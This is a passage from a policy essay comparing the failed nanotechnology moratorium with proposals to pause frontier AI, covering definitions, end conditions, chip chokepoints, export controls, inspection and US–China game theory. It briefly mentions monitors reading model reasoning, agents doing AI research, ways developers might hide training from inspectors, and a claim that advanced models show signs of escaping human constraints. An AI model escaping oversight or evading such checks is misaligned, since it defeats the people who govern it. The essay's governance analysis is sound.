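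The treaty also needs to define AI, which raises a problem similar to the problem of defining nanotechnology. Scher and colleagues concede that their wording may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers and image recognition. But if they narrowed it to today's methods, researchers could switch to a method that the treaty did not mention.

Superintelligence is harder to turn into a rule. The 2025 statement uses the word for AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues use it for AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system could meet the first definition but not the second. Under either definition, an inspector would need a finished system to examine, and by then a ban would have failed. The treaty therefore relies, in effect, on a compute threshold. It legally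 presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

In 2026 attention moved to AI systems that help build their successors. Amodei thinks people wrongly treat this as either happening or not happening. He describes a spectrum instead, in a passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human understanding the process. His waiting period of 60 to 90 days is an attempt to draw a line between the two. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which someone would have to define.

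Others at the AI Futures Project would restrict research whether people or AIs do it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company may use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in their illustration of an unrestricted company. They count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a related idea, a freeze, as a level of capability above which companies may not use models for AI research at all.

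In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that companies instead compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −log *p*, and the average error over a large body of text is the log-perplexity. Pachocki expects new and surprising abilities to appear as log-perplexity falls, and he suggests common limits based partly on it.

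This measures something closer to ability than compute does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, who called it much better than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. But it has its own loopholes:

- Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, so its models get lower scores per token without being better, as Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy.
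- A company could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, so is its perplexity. An auditor would catch that one, but perhaps not a subtler version.
- The limit would apply to pre-training, while companies also improve models a great deal in later stages of training.

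Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be better than nothing, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance.

### The same four cases under each definition

The differences are easier to see with particular projects in mind. Suppose a government wants to know which of these a halt would cover.

The first is a very large training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, designed by human engineers.

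The second is a small model distilled from a large one, which means it learns by imitating the large model's output. Engineers estimate training compute as roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion weights that learns from a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 20,000 times less than the large run.

The third is an existing model whose owner makes it more capable without changing its weights, by letting it work much longer on each question or by running many copies at once.

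The fourth is a team of AI agents doing AI research. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes an example in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

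| Definition | Very large training run | Small distilled model | More compute at use | Agents doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More powerful than GPT-4" | Covered | Depends on the meaning of "powerful" | Not covered | Only if they train such a model |
| EU and US thresholds | Covered, but not halted | Normally not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Banned | Needs approval and monitoring | Not limited | Banned if it advances towards superintelligence |
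| Superintelligence | Nobody can tell in advance | Unlikely to be covered | Covered if the result outperforms people | Unclear |
| Amodei's waiting period | Only if the newest model helps | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered for 60 to 90 days |
| Larsen and Dean's 15% cap | Counts towards the cap | Probably counts | Does not count when serving customers | Counts towards the cap |
| Perplexity limit | Covered if it predicts text too well | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

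The large run is the only case that most of the definitions handle well. The distilled model is a less serious gap than it would otherwise be, because a halt on large models would also limit what small ones could learn from them. The AI Futures Project uses this point to argue for slowing American companies, since Chinese developers would then have weaker American models to distil from.

Running a model with more compute gets around nearly all of the proposed limits. Scher and colleagues recognize this. They write that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run, governments would have to control use as well as training, and that controls on use would be more invasive. This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

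A rule based on training compute would not cover the agents' work at all. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, $18,000 buys at most about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a three-hundredth of the European threshold. A rule based on the purpose of research might not cover it either, because this was a safety project. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's voluntary version of the waiting period lets new models continue with safety and security work. Yet agents that can design experiments about supervising models can presumably also design experiments about improving them. Larsen and Dean's rule counts work that serves both purposes, which makes it stricter but also more likely to delay research that everyone wants.

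The AI proposals are less overbroad than the calls for a nanotechnology moratorium were. A size limit covered whole industries that had nothing to do with the alleged danger, whereas a compute threshold exempts nearly all AI developers. The usual fault in the AI definitions is that they miss systems they should cover, and they will miss more as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

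### What would end the halt

Anthropic argues in its June essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Hardly any of the proposals specify all three.

Pat Mooney of the ETC Group thought that agreement on safety protocols and oversight could end a moratorium quickly. Whether he was right depends on how much evidence the protocols required. The British academies could already recommend a rudimentary protocol in July 2004, without new science, by advising factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. But to learn how toxic the particles were, how long they persisted and whether they built up in living things, the academies proposed a research centre costing £5–6 million a year for ten years. A moratorium that ended once handling rules were in place might have lasted months, while one that waited for this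 knowledge might have lasted beyond 2014. The ETC Group moved between these two kinds of condition without naming anyone to judge whether either had been met.

The six months in the 2023 letter seems the clearest end point proposed, but Brookings foresaw difficulties as the date approached. Some people would want an extension, others would want the pause lifted, and others would want different rules, while companies tried to plan their hiring. The letter also called for "at least" six months, and did not explain what would follow if the laboratories had no shared safety protocols by then.

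The 2025 statement replaces the date with two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. These are closer to what the signatories care about, but nobody is responsible for certifying that they have been met. It is also unclear how many scientists could dissent before there was no consensus, or whether a referendum or a run of opinion polls would count as public support. People who want a very long halt may not mind this uncertainty, but a government asked to agree to one probably would.

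Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions, including a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), agreement on which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry development forward. Under their draft, the United States and China would each have a veto over changes to the limits, so either could keep the halt going against the other's wishes.

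The Sanders–Casar bill has the easiest condition to check, at least for its temporary pause: a regulator exists, has issued rules and has a process for reviewing models. But an agency can meet that condition with poor rules.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would stay below a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by developing a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. This technical milestone is the nearest equivalent to Mooney's protocols. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that we know of no way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and are unlikely to find one soon.

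I find that objection hard to answer, and it marks a difference from nanotechnology. Toxicologists in 2003 had conflicting results on nanotubes, but they knew they could settle the matter by exposing animals to a known dose and examining their lungs. There is no accepted equivalent for an AI system more capable than its examiners. An honest condition for ending an AI pause may therefore have to be a rule about who decides and on what evidence, with the evidence itself still to be worked out.

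A fixed wait for each model avoids the problem because it requires no finding, but it may achieve very little. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop outright, took the company's own 14-day version and supposed that six more generations of models remain before humans lose control. The waits would then total 84 days. Waits of 90 days would total 540 days, about a year and a half. Both totals assume no progress during the waits, but under Amodei's plan staff could continue working with older models.

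### What anyone would have done with the time

Amodei's case against the 2023 pause was that nobody had a good answer to this question. In his September 2026 essay, he points out that the models of that time were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had little to study.

This seems largely right about laboratory research. It applies even better to the ETC Group's proposed ban on molecular manufacturing, because there was no machine to study. It does not apply to the group's demand about nanoparticles, which were already on sale and which toxicologists could have studied throughout a halt.

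But the Future of Life Institute wanted more than research on models. Its letter also asked for regulators, tracking of computing power and rules on liability, and a country can work on all of these before a dangerous model exists. That is arguably the best time to hire inspectors and give them legal powers. Anthropic's own essay notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build their infrastructure and trust, and adds that "we don't have that long". If so, 2023 was a better time to begin than 2026. Amodei also counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and people could have deliberated in 2023 too.

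This reply has two problems. First, six months would not have been enough. The AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Second, governments could build institutions without a pause, as Britain did when it set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 while the laboratories kept training. A pause would have slowed the technology those institutions had to keep up with, and perhaps added some pressure to finish building them. That is worth something, but it supports a halt lasting years, which the 2023 letter did not request.

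Larsen and Dean have since combined the two uses of time. They estimate that their 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to make AI safe. They want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime, such as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

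## Is there something scarce that a government could control?

A treaty of that kind would have to bind people who wanted to continue, including some who would do so in secret. Bill Joy expected control to be hard because the new technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would require only knowledge. So far he looks roughly right about nanotechnology and wrong about the most capable AI, which depends on chips from factories that only a few companies know how to run.

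### Four tests

A chokepoint is an input that an activity cannot do without and that few suppliers control, so that limiting the input limits the activity. A government looking for one can ask four questions:

1. Does the activity really need this input?
2. Do only a few people supply it?
3. Can outsiders detect it and count it?
4. Are the substitutes poor?

Highly enriched uranium does well on all four criteria. A bomb needs fissile material, few plants can enrich uranium, inspectors can weigh the product, and the main alternative, plutonium, is also hard to make. Every data centre needs electricity, but electricity fails as a chokepoint for AI because almost anyone can supply some.

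### Nearly all the microscopes

Nanotechnology seemed to have a chokepoint. In *The Big Down*, ETC Group reported that one New York company, Veeco, had almost 90% of the world market for high-resolution atomic force microscopes. A basic one cost about $175,000.

An atomic force microscope moves a needle-like tip on a flexible arm across a surface and records how far the arm rises and falls, which gives a map fine enough to show individual molecules. With the scanning tunnelling microscope, an older related instrument, researchers can also pick up single atoms and put them down elsewhere. In 1989 IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. ETC Group called atomic force microscopes the prerequisite tool for the field and used the number in each country, which was five for South Africa, as a rough measure of scientific capacity.

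So the microscopes pass the tests on suppliers and counting but fail the first test, because nobody needs one to make nanoparticles. Manufacturers make them in bulk by fairly ordinary chemistry, without placing atoms individually. In one method of making carbon nanotubes, for example, they heat graphite with a little metal catalyst to about 1,200°C. The carbon breaks up into atoms, which form tubes on their own as they condense. ETC Group counted about 55 companies making nanotubes, and a Californian firm would sell anyone a nanotube furnace for $89,000, about half the price of the microscope. The price of buckyballs, a spherical relative of nanotubes, fell from about $600 a gram in 1999 to $30 in 2002.

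Veeco's position was also weaker than its market share suggests. The company had bought three other makers of the microscopes along with important patents, so several firms had already worked out how to build them. Veeco was also helping to spread the microscopes, and in September 2002 it set up a centre in Beijing with its own instruments.

Restricting Veeco's microscope sales would have slowed laboratory research but barely affected the sunscreen trade, the reverse of what ETC Group first asked for. The microscopes mattered more to molecular manufacturing, where using them to move single atoms was one of the few techniques available. ETC Group knew of only one company working solely on molecular manufacturing, Zyvex in Texas. But nearly everyone else in nanoscience used the same instruments, so restricting them would have hindered a whole field to stop one small firm.

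Governments could probably have enforced part of the nanotechnology moratorium, so unenforceability alone does not explain why it failed. Governments often ban products that are easy to make, since companies that want customers have to advertise, and an official can buy the product and test it. Many countries have banned asbestos, for example, which people simply dig out of the ground. Enforcing the July 2002 demand for a halt to commercial production of new nanomaterials would have depended more on product regulators than on having something scarce to control. The lack of anything scarce to control was a much bigger problem for the later demand that laboratories stop as well.

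### The machines behind the models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the standard account of why AI is different in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compared the ingredients of an AI system, which are compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and rated compute "high" on four properties: outsiders can detect it, its owner can keep others from using it, people can measure it, and few companies supply it. Algorithms scored low on the first two, because anyone can copy an idea without the original owner losing it. Talent was hard to measure, and they thought civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control it. Finished models scored poorly on detection because a copy is just a file.

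The physical supply chain starts with lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all of them, after decades of development that cost billions of dollars. Chip factories use lithography machines to make processors. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia designed over 90% of the chips that data centres used for AI. Google and others design their own, but that does little to weaken the chokepoint as long as they depend on the same few factories.

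An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to keep it from waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate that market. Finally, a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of finished chips in one data centre or a few linked ones, with power and cooling to match. Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations working at the frontier.

| Input | Is it necessary? | Suppliers | Can outsiders find and count it? | Substitutes |
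|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic force microscopes | Not for making particles | One dominant firm | Yes, from sales records | Other microscopes, for many uses |
| Graphite, metal catalyst and a furnace | Yes, for most nanotubes | Very many | No | Several other methods |
| EUV lithography machines | For the most advanced chips | One | Yes | Older machines, at a large cost in efficiency |
| Advanced chip factories | Yes | Very few | Yes | Less advanced factories |
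| High-bandwidth memory | For current AI chips | Three main firms | Yes at the factory, less easily later | Slower memory |
| AI chips | Yes | Few designers | Yes, until somebody resells them | More chips of a weaker kind |
| Large data centres | For the largest training runs | Dozens of operators | Yes, from power and cooling | Smaller linked sites |
| Frontier developers | Yes | A handful at the very front | Yes | New companies using published models |

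The British academies defined nanotechnology broadly enough to include making advanced chips. By that definition, the field did develop a chokepoint, but it was in chipmaking, the one branch that no campaigner wanted to stop.

Sastry and colleagues did not claim that the chokepoint would last, noting that market shares could change and that countries cut off from chips have a reason to build their own supply chain. Resourceful researchers can also limit the effect of controls. American export controls left Chinese AI researchers with far less computing power, but they continued to do good research, and the Carnegie Endowment (July 2026) described them as "incredibly inventive."

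### Export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and has changed its policy several times since. These controls are the most serious attempt so far to use chips as a chokepoint.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, extended those controls to more chipmaking equipment and some high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Officials had denied applications to sell advanced chips to China by default, but in January 2026 they began judging applications for certain chips case by case, according to the bureau's *Revision to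 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

That left a gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in another country. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The bureau did not order legitimate data centres to stop their existing work.

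The bureau tightened the rules on 19 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the change the first policy response to a scandal around Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier that month. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected far more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

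- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Most sales to American companies in those countries are exempt.
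- The bureau formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The threshold for "significant" is a combined score of 12 million. Officials score each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 760 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. That is the largest run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit anyone.

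So the November rule is not nearly strict enough to enforce a halt, because officials wrote it for a different purpose. Morrison Foerster describes the programme as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier AI. The controls ration compute by nationality and let American developers use as much as they can buy, whereas a pause would have to ration it by use. Much of the machinery would be the same, including licences, checks on customers, a way of scoring chips and a legal duty to know what happens inside a data centre. Most of that was new or did not exist when the Future of Life Institute published its letter in 2023.

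### An order to one company

A government can also restrict developers directly instead of controlling chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts both episodes and concludes that the government now has a de facto licensing system. An executive order issued around the same time had promised a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

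Nothing comparable happened to a nanotechnology company. The order settles one practical doubt about a pause by showing that an American government can take a frontier model away from its users within days, without a new law or treaty.

But withdrawing a model is easier than halting research. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, and customers use them over the internet, so the company could cut off access centrally and the public could see that it had. To stop a training run inside the company, officials would have to know about it. The order also applied to one company in one country and lasted 19 days. It would have achieved little against a developer that had already published its model's weights.

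### A limit that keeps shrinking

Suppose governments did agree on a cap and enforced it well. Better algorithms would still erode it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. To hold capability constant, a limit on the size of a computing cluster has to fall at the same rate. If the limit starts at *N*₀ chips, then after *t* years it has to be

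*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ / 3ᵗ

A limit of 1,000 chips must therefore fall to about 333 after one year, 111 after two and 37 after three. In a little under four years it reaches 16, the number of chips the draft treaty would let people keep without monitoring.

If the limits stay fixed, they will become less effective as training becomes more efficient. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so the allowance looks safe today. But after three years of threefold annual improvements, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over two months. At a constant $2 an hour per chip, the cost would fall from about $1.4 million to about $50,000, which is less than the price of the nanotube furnace in 2002.

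Without the treaty's restrictions on research, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they do not think anyone should monitor those. Inspectors could plan for a steady threefold yearly fall in the computation needed, but a single idea can cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated 7.2 times, equal to about two years' progress. But a halt would probably slow the trend somewhat even without a ban on research, because people discover better training methods largely by training models.

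Chips also keep improving and factories keep making them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries and assumes that total computing power doubles every six months while it lasts. A country that cheats late in the pause has more computing power to use, so monitoring has to become stricter just to deter cheating as well as before. In Gan's illustrative example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes a voluntary agreement impossible from the first day. The inputs are assumptions, and a real halt might well reduce demand for chips. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that governments could set up a monitoring system once and leave it alone.

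Open-weight models also weaken control over chips, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A government cannot recall those weights by restricting chips later. Running or modifying a copy, including removing its safeguards, takes far less compute than training the original. Open weights therefore make AI harder to control, roughly as cheap furnaces did with nanotubes, but only up to the level of the best open-weight model already released.

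The second is smuggling. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that Huang, by then back in charge of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with its chips into China. Smuggling does more damage to a halt than to export controls. An export control that stops most chips still leaves a rival short of them. Under a halt, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Missing 1% of a very large stock could therefore be dangerous.

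### What an inspector could find

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the optimistic case for inspection. Inspectors would work on site at laboratories and data centres, examine the hardware and question employees, as they do at banks and nuclear power plants. The article compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing.

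It seems possible to monitor a large, declared data centre. Inspectors can count the chips and compare the number with sales records and the site's electricity use. They can also monitor communication between the chips, which must exchange data constantly when thousands of them train one model. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors first establish whether a site is training new models or running existing ones. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods.

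Inspectors would have to be there in person, at least at first. Engineers are working on chips that could report their own use, but the methods are immature, and an owner might defeat them by refusing to update the software. Sastry and colleagues describe bolder designs. One is a chip that works normally alone but cannot connect to enough others for a huge training run. Another would let a large run start only if several parties each gave permission. Either could replace some inspectors, but nobody has built such chips yet, and millions of ordinary ones are already in use.

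The harder cases are of four kinds.

Inspectors can't check an undeclared site until someone finds it. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's list, so the coalition would have to search for chips itself.

From outside, training a model can look a lot like serving customers. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and rewarding the successes, and most of that computation consists of running the model. A thousand AI agents doing AI research would look even more like serving customers. To tell these uses apart, inspectors may need to see what the models are working on, which exposes trade secrets and users' private conversations. Sastry and colleagues list both among the main risks of governing compute.

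**Capability.** An inspector who knows exactly how many operations went into a model still does not know what it can do.

**Ideas.** Nobody can detect a better algorithm by counting chips, and a researcher can carry one out of the building in their head.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treated much of this as unsolved. Their agenda contains about 400 research questions, including how governments could prevent anyone from using known compute to violate a halt. They wanted countries to build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal ability to stop, before deciding whether to use it. The 1,171 AI company employees requested something similar a year later.

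The treaty would police ideas through the people able to develop them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and protect those who report violations. Joy's proposal for relinquishment also relied on whistleblowers.

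## Would the country that paused lose to its rivals?

A government able to enforce a halt at home might still refuse to order one, because its rivals would be free to carry on. This objection has three premises:

1. If one country stops, its rivals will continue.
2. It matters a great deal who is ahead.
3. A country that loses its lead cannot win it back after the pause.

The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions. If coming second is acceptable, for example, or the country can catch up later, a pause puts it at some disadvantage but doesn't make it lose to its rivals.

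### Two countries, four outcomes

The economist Gan gives a numerical example of the two-country model discussed earlier, using values chosen for illustration and not estimated from data. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at an additional 4. In a race, each expects half of that extra value. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and waiting lowers it by 0.2.

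If both countries race, each has a 60% chance of surviving and receiving 1 + 2 = 3. Subtracting the 0.8 cost of development gives an expected payoff of 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. The other results are calculated the same way, and country A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If country A expects country B to race, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by racing, so it does worse by pausing alone. If A expects B to pause, racing is still better, at 3.2 against 2.5. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause does nothing to solve it if no one checks that it is kept.

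Inspection can solve it. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, and the other country then restarts its own programme, which puts both back in the race. Cheating is now worth

*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2

The expected payoff from cheating falls below 2.5, the value of honest cooperation, once the chance of detection, *q*, passes about 32%. So cheating can be a worse choice than cooperating even if inspectors miss most of it. Inspection could also lower each country's payoff from cooperating by up to 1.5, the difference between cooperating and racing, before the country preferred to race.

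The same arithmetic shows when a country should pause alone. If the chance that a two-way race ends in catastrophe is above about 53%, rather than 40%, racing is worth less than 0.6, and a country does better by waiting even while its rival advances. So people who think a race would probably kill everyone are consistent in recommending that a country stop unilaterally. Much of their disagreement with people who raise the competitiveness objection is about that probability.

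### Thirty governments and a market for nanoparticles

In nanotechnology, the premise that rivals would continue was sound. US federal spending on the field rose from $116 million in 1997 to $422 million in 2001, and the president requested $710 million for 2003. More than 30 governments had nanotechnology programmes. ETC Group's *The Big Down* put public funding in the United States, Japan and Europe at about $2 billion a year, so the American request was about a third of the total. If the United States alone had halted, most publicly funded work would have continued elsewhere.

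The other premises were weak for nanomaterials. A country that stopped making new nanoparticles for two years would have lost sales and probably some patents. Afterwards its companies could have bought furnaces and hired chemists, since early success with carbon nanotubes gave nobody the power to shut latecomers out. Molecular manufacturing, by contrast, might have given a permanent advantage to the first country to own a factory that could copy itself, but there was hardly a race because no government was close to building one.

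Opponents of a moratorium warned that it would push work elsewhere, but they worried more about outlaws than rival states. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's warning about a black market was typical. At a House Science Committee hearing in April 2003, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that abandoning broad areas of technology would drive them underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise. The center also argued that delay would hurt the poor. Its president, Mike Treder, wanted the benefits of advanced nanotechnology to reach every level of society and thought more research was the quickest way to achieve that. National rivalry appeared mainly in the budgets and in Congress's stated purpose for its 2003 act, which was to secure American leadership.

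The ETC Group's recommendations addressed governments in general and did not deal with rivalry between them. The group's proposed convention would have included ways to monitor new technologies, but the recommendations did not list countries that had to stop together or set out an agreed response if one of them, such as Japan, carried on. They also did not explain why any country should go first. For sunscreen ingredients, there was a reasonable case for going first, because a country that did so would not have lost much.

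### The claim that a pause would help China

When the Future of Life Institute proposed its six-month pause in 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed it because it would "simply benefit China". Nobody paused, but Anthropic estimated in a written answer to the U.S. Congress (2025) that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had temporarily narrowed the American lead from 18 months to 6. A pause might have narrowed the lead further, so this doesn't refute Schmidt, but it does show that racing doesn't guarantee staying ahead.

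Anthropic holds the second premise strongly. Its essay about two possible futures for the United States and China in 2028 argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and that their main task now is "to avoid squandering our advantage". Amodei wants to slow down without giving up that lead. He argued in September that companies that slowed down together would not sacrifice it, and his November essay proposes both coordinating with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls".

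How much a pause would cost the leader depends on where the follower's progress comes from. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research but also learns from the leader, and it has less to learn as it draws closer. A simplified version with constant speeds shows the effect. Call the gap 100 points. The follower gains 3.4 points a month through its own work and also closes about 13% of whatever gap remains. When the leader halts, the follower is gaining nearly 17 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. By the time 20 points are left, it gains only 6 a month. It needs 12 months to draw level. In general the time is

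*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap when the leader stops, *a* is the follower's own monthly progress and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader.

Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgement, then worked backwards to find how much the follower must be borrowing. In the fuller version of the model, this was about 81% of the follower's initial progress. Someone who thinks Chinese developers are more self-reliant than that should expect them to catch up sooner.

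If the judgement is right, the leading country could pause alone for a while. In the model, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leading country pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both countries do so, it falls to 27%. But pausing alone uses up the leading country's whole lead, and the result assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the leading country's pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%.

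Gan finds that some ways of slowing down at home are worse than not slowing at all. If a rival keeps racing, two of the AI Futures Project's pacing options increase the global risk: the ceiling on risk raises it from 80% to 97%, and the delay before companies use new models in their own research raises it to 87%. Both options slow the leader late in the race, when models are most dangerous, so the follower can catch up at that stage. The competitiveness objection is strongest against these options, and it applies to the timing of a slowdown as much as to slowing itself.

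### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the working groups were important. The next round of talks, in November, was to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that neither side agreed to slow down.

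President Trump has resisted a slowdown on these grounds. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that he would not allow rules that stifled it. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also announced an agreement between Trump and Xi to keep a human involved in any major military operation. That agreement limits how the two countries use AI, but not how capable they make it.

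Chinese officials talk more about losing control of AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that a runaway growth in AI's intelligence could threaten human survival. But at the Shenzhen meeting Xi also called AI an engine of growth and urged his neighbours to use more of it, so these warnings shouldn't be read as an offer to stop.

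So the premise that rivals would continue looks correct for now, whether the United States or China paused. Nobody knows whether that would change if one side offered a mutual and verified slowdown, because no American president has made the offer. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the United States to discuss the speed of AI development with China. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it "far more foolish" not to find out whether China was willing to talk.

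### How long an agreement could last

Suppose they did agree. Both countries stop improving their models, with one still six months behind the other, and both continue safety research. Gan asks how long such an agreement could hold if either country may leave when it stops being worthwhile. The argument goes step by step:

1. While both comply, the gap between them stays the same.
2. Their stock of chips keeps growing. With computing power doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every year.
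3. A follower that cheats late in the pause starts from the same place as one that cheats early, but has more computing power. It would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 after two years.
4. The leader has only that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. This is its response time, and any delay in restarting shortens it.
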